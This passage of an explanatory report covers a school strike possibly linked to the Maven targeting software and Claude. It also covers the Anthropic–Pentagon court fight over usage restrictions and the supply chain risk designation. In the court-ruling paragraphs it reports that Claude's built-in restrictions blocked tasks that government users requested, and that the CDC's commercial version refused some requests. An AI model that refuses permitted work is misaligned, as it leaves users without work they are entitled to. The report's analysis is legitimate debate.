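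Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike and said a human makes the final decision. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school as a target or that Claude was involved.

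It is also unclear how much people checked before making the decision. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had less than half an hour per target. Planners may, however, have checked many targets long before the war. An investigation should establish who checked this target, when, and with what information.

If the press accounts of outdated intelligence are right, testing the model alone might not have revealed the problem. A model can summarise a file perfectly and still give a wrong answer because the file is old. A simple rule could help by stopping the software from proposing any target without recent images, or any building on a list of protected sites. The rule would rely on the list being accurate and complete, but engineers could test it fully, and it would not require a tired analyst to notice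 that a file is old.

### May a supplier restrict military uses?

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over such uses when the war began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute started. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

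Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. When it refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

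| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The government responded to the refusal of an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance |

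The case for the government is that elected leaders, not companies, are responsible for military decisions. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes this argument against the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the Pentagon's business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave an example in which a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.

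The California judge, Rita Lin, who also ruled in the Workday case, described one such incident in more detail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The usage policy for military work was different, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A commander's main risk from that policy was therefore a legal dispute rather than a model that suddenly stopped working. Such a dispute would still be harmful during a war, but the Pentagon could have avoided it by switching suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

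The two appeal judges in the majority held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, regardless of its motives. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as aimed at malicious actors who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn openly stated licence terms into a security risk. This concern seems justified, because if a supplier can lose far more than one contract by stating what its model can't safely do, other suppliers have a reason not to disclose such limits.

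Both sides relied partly on the technology's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They saw this as a reason to let the government exclude a supplier it did not trust. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason for caution about autonomous weapons built on any company's language model.

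Neither court had to decide whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to select targets. A clause allowing all lawful uses leaves that decision to the armed forces, but they still need evidence for each use. If they overrule a supplier's advice, they should take on the provider's duties, as customers do under the AI Act when they adopt a high-risk use that the provider has excluded. They would then have to test the use themselves and have someone outside the programme review the results before deployment.

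The appeal ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still buy from companies that accept all lawful uses.
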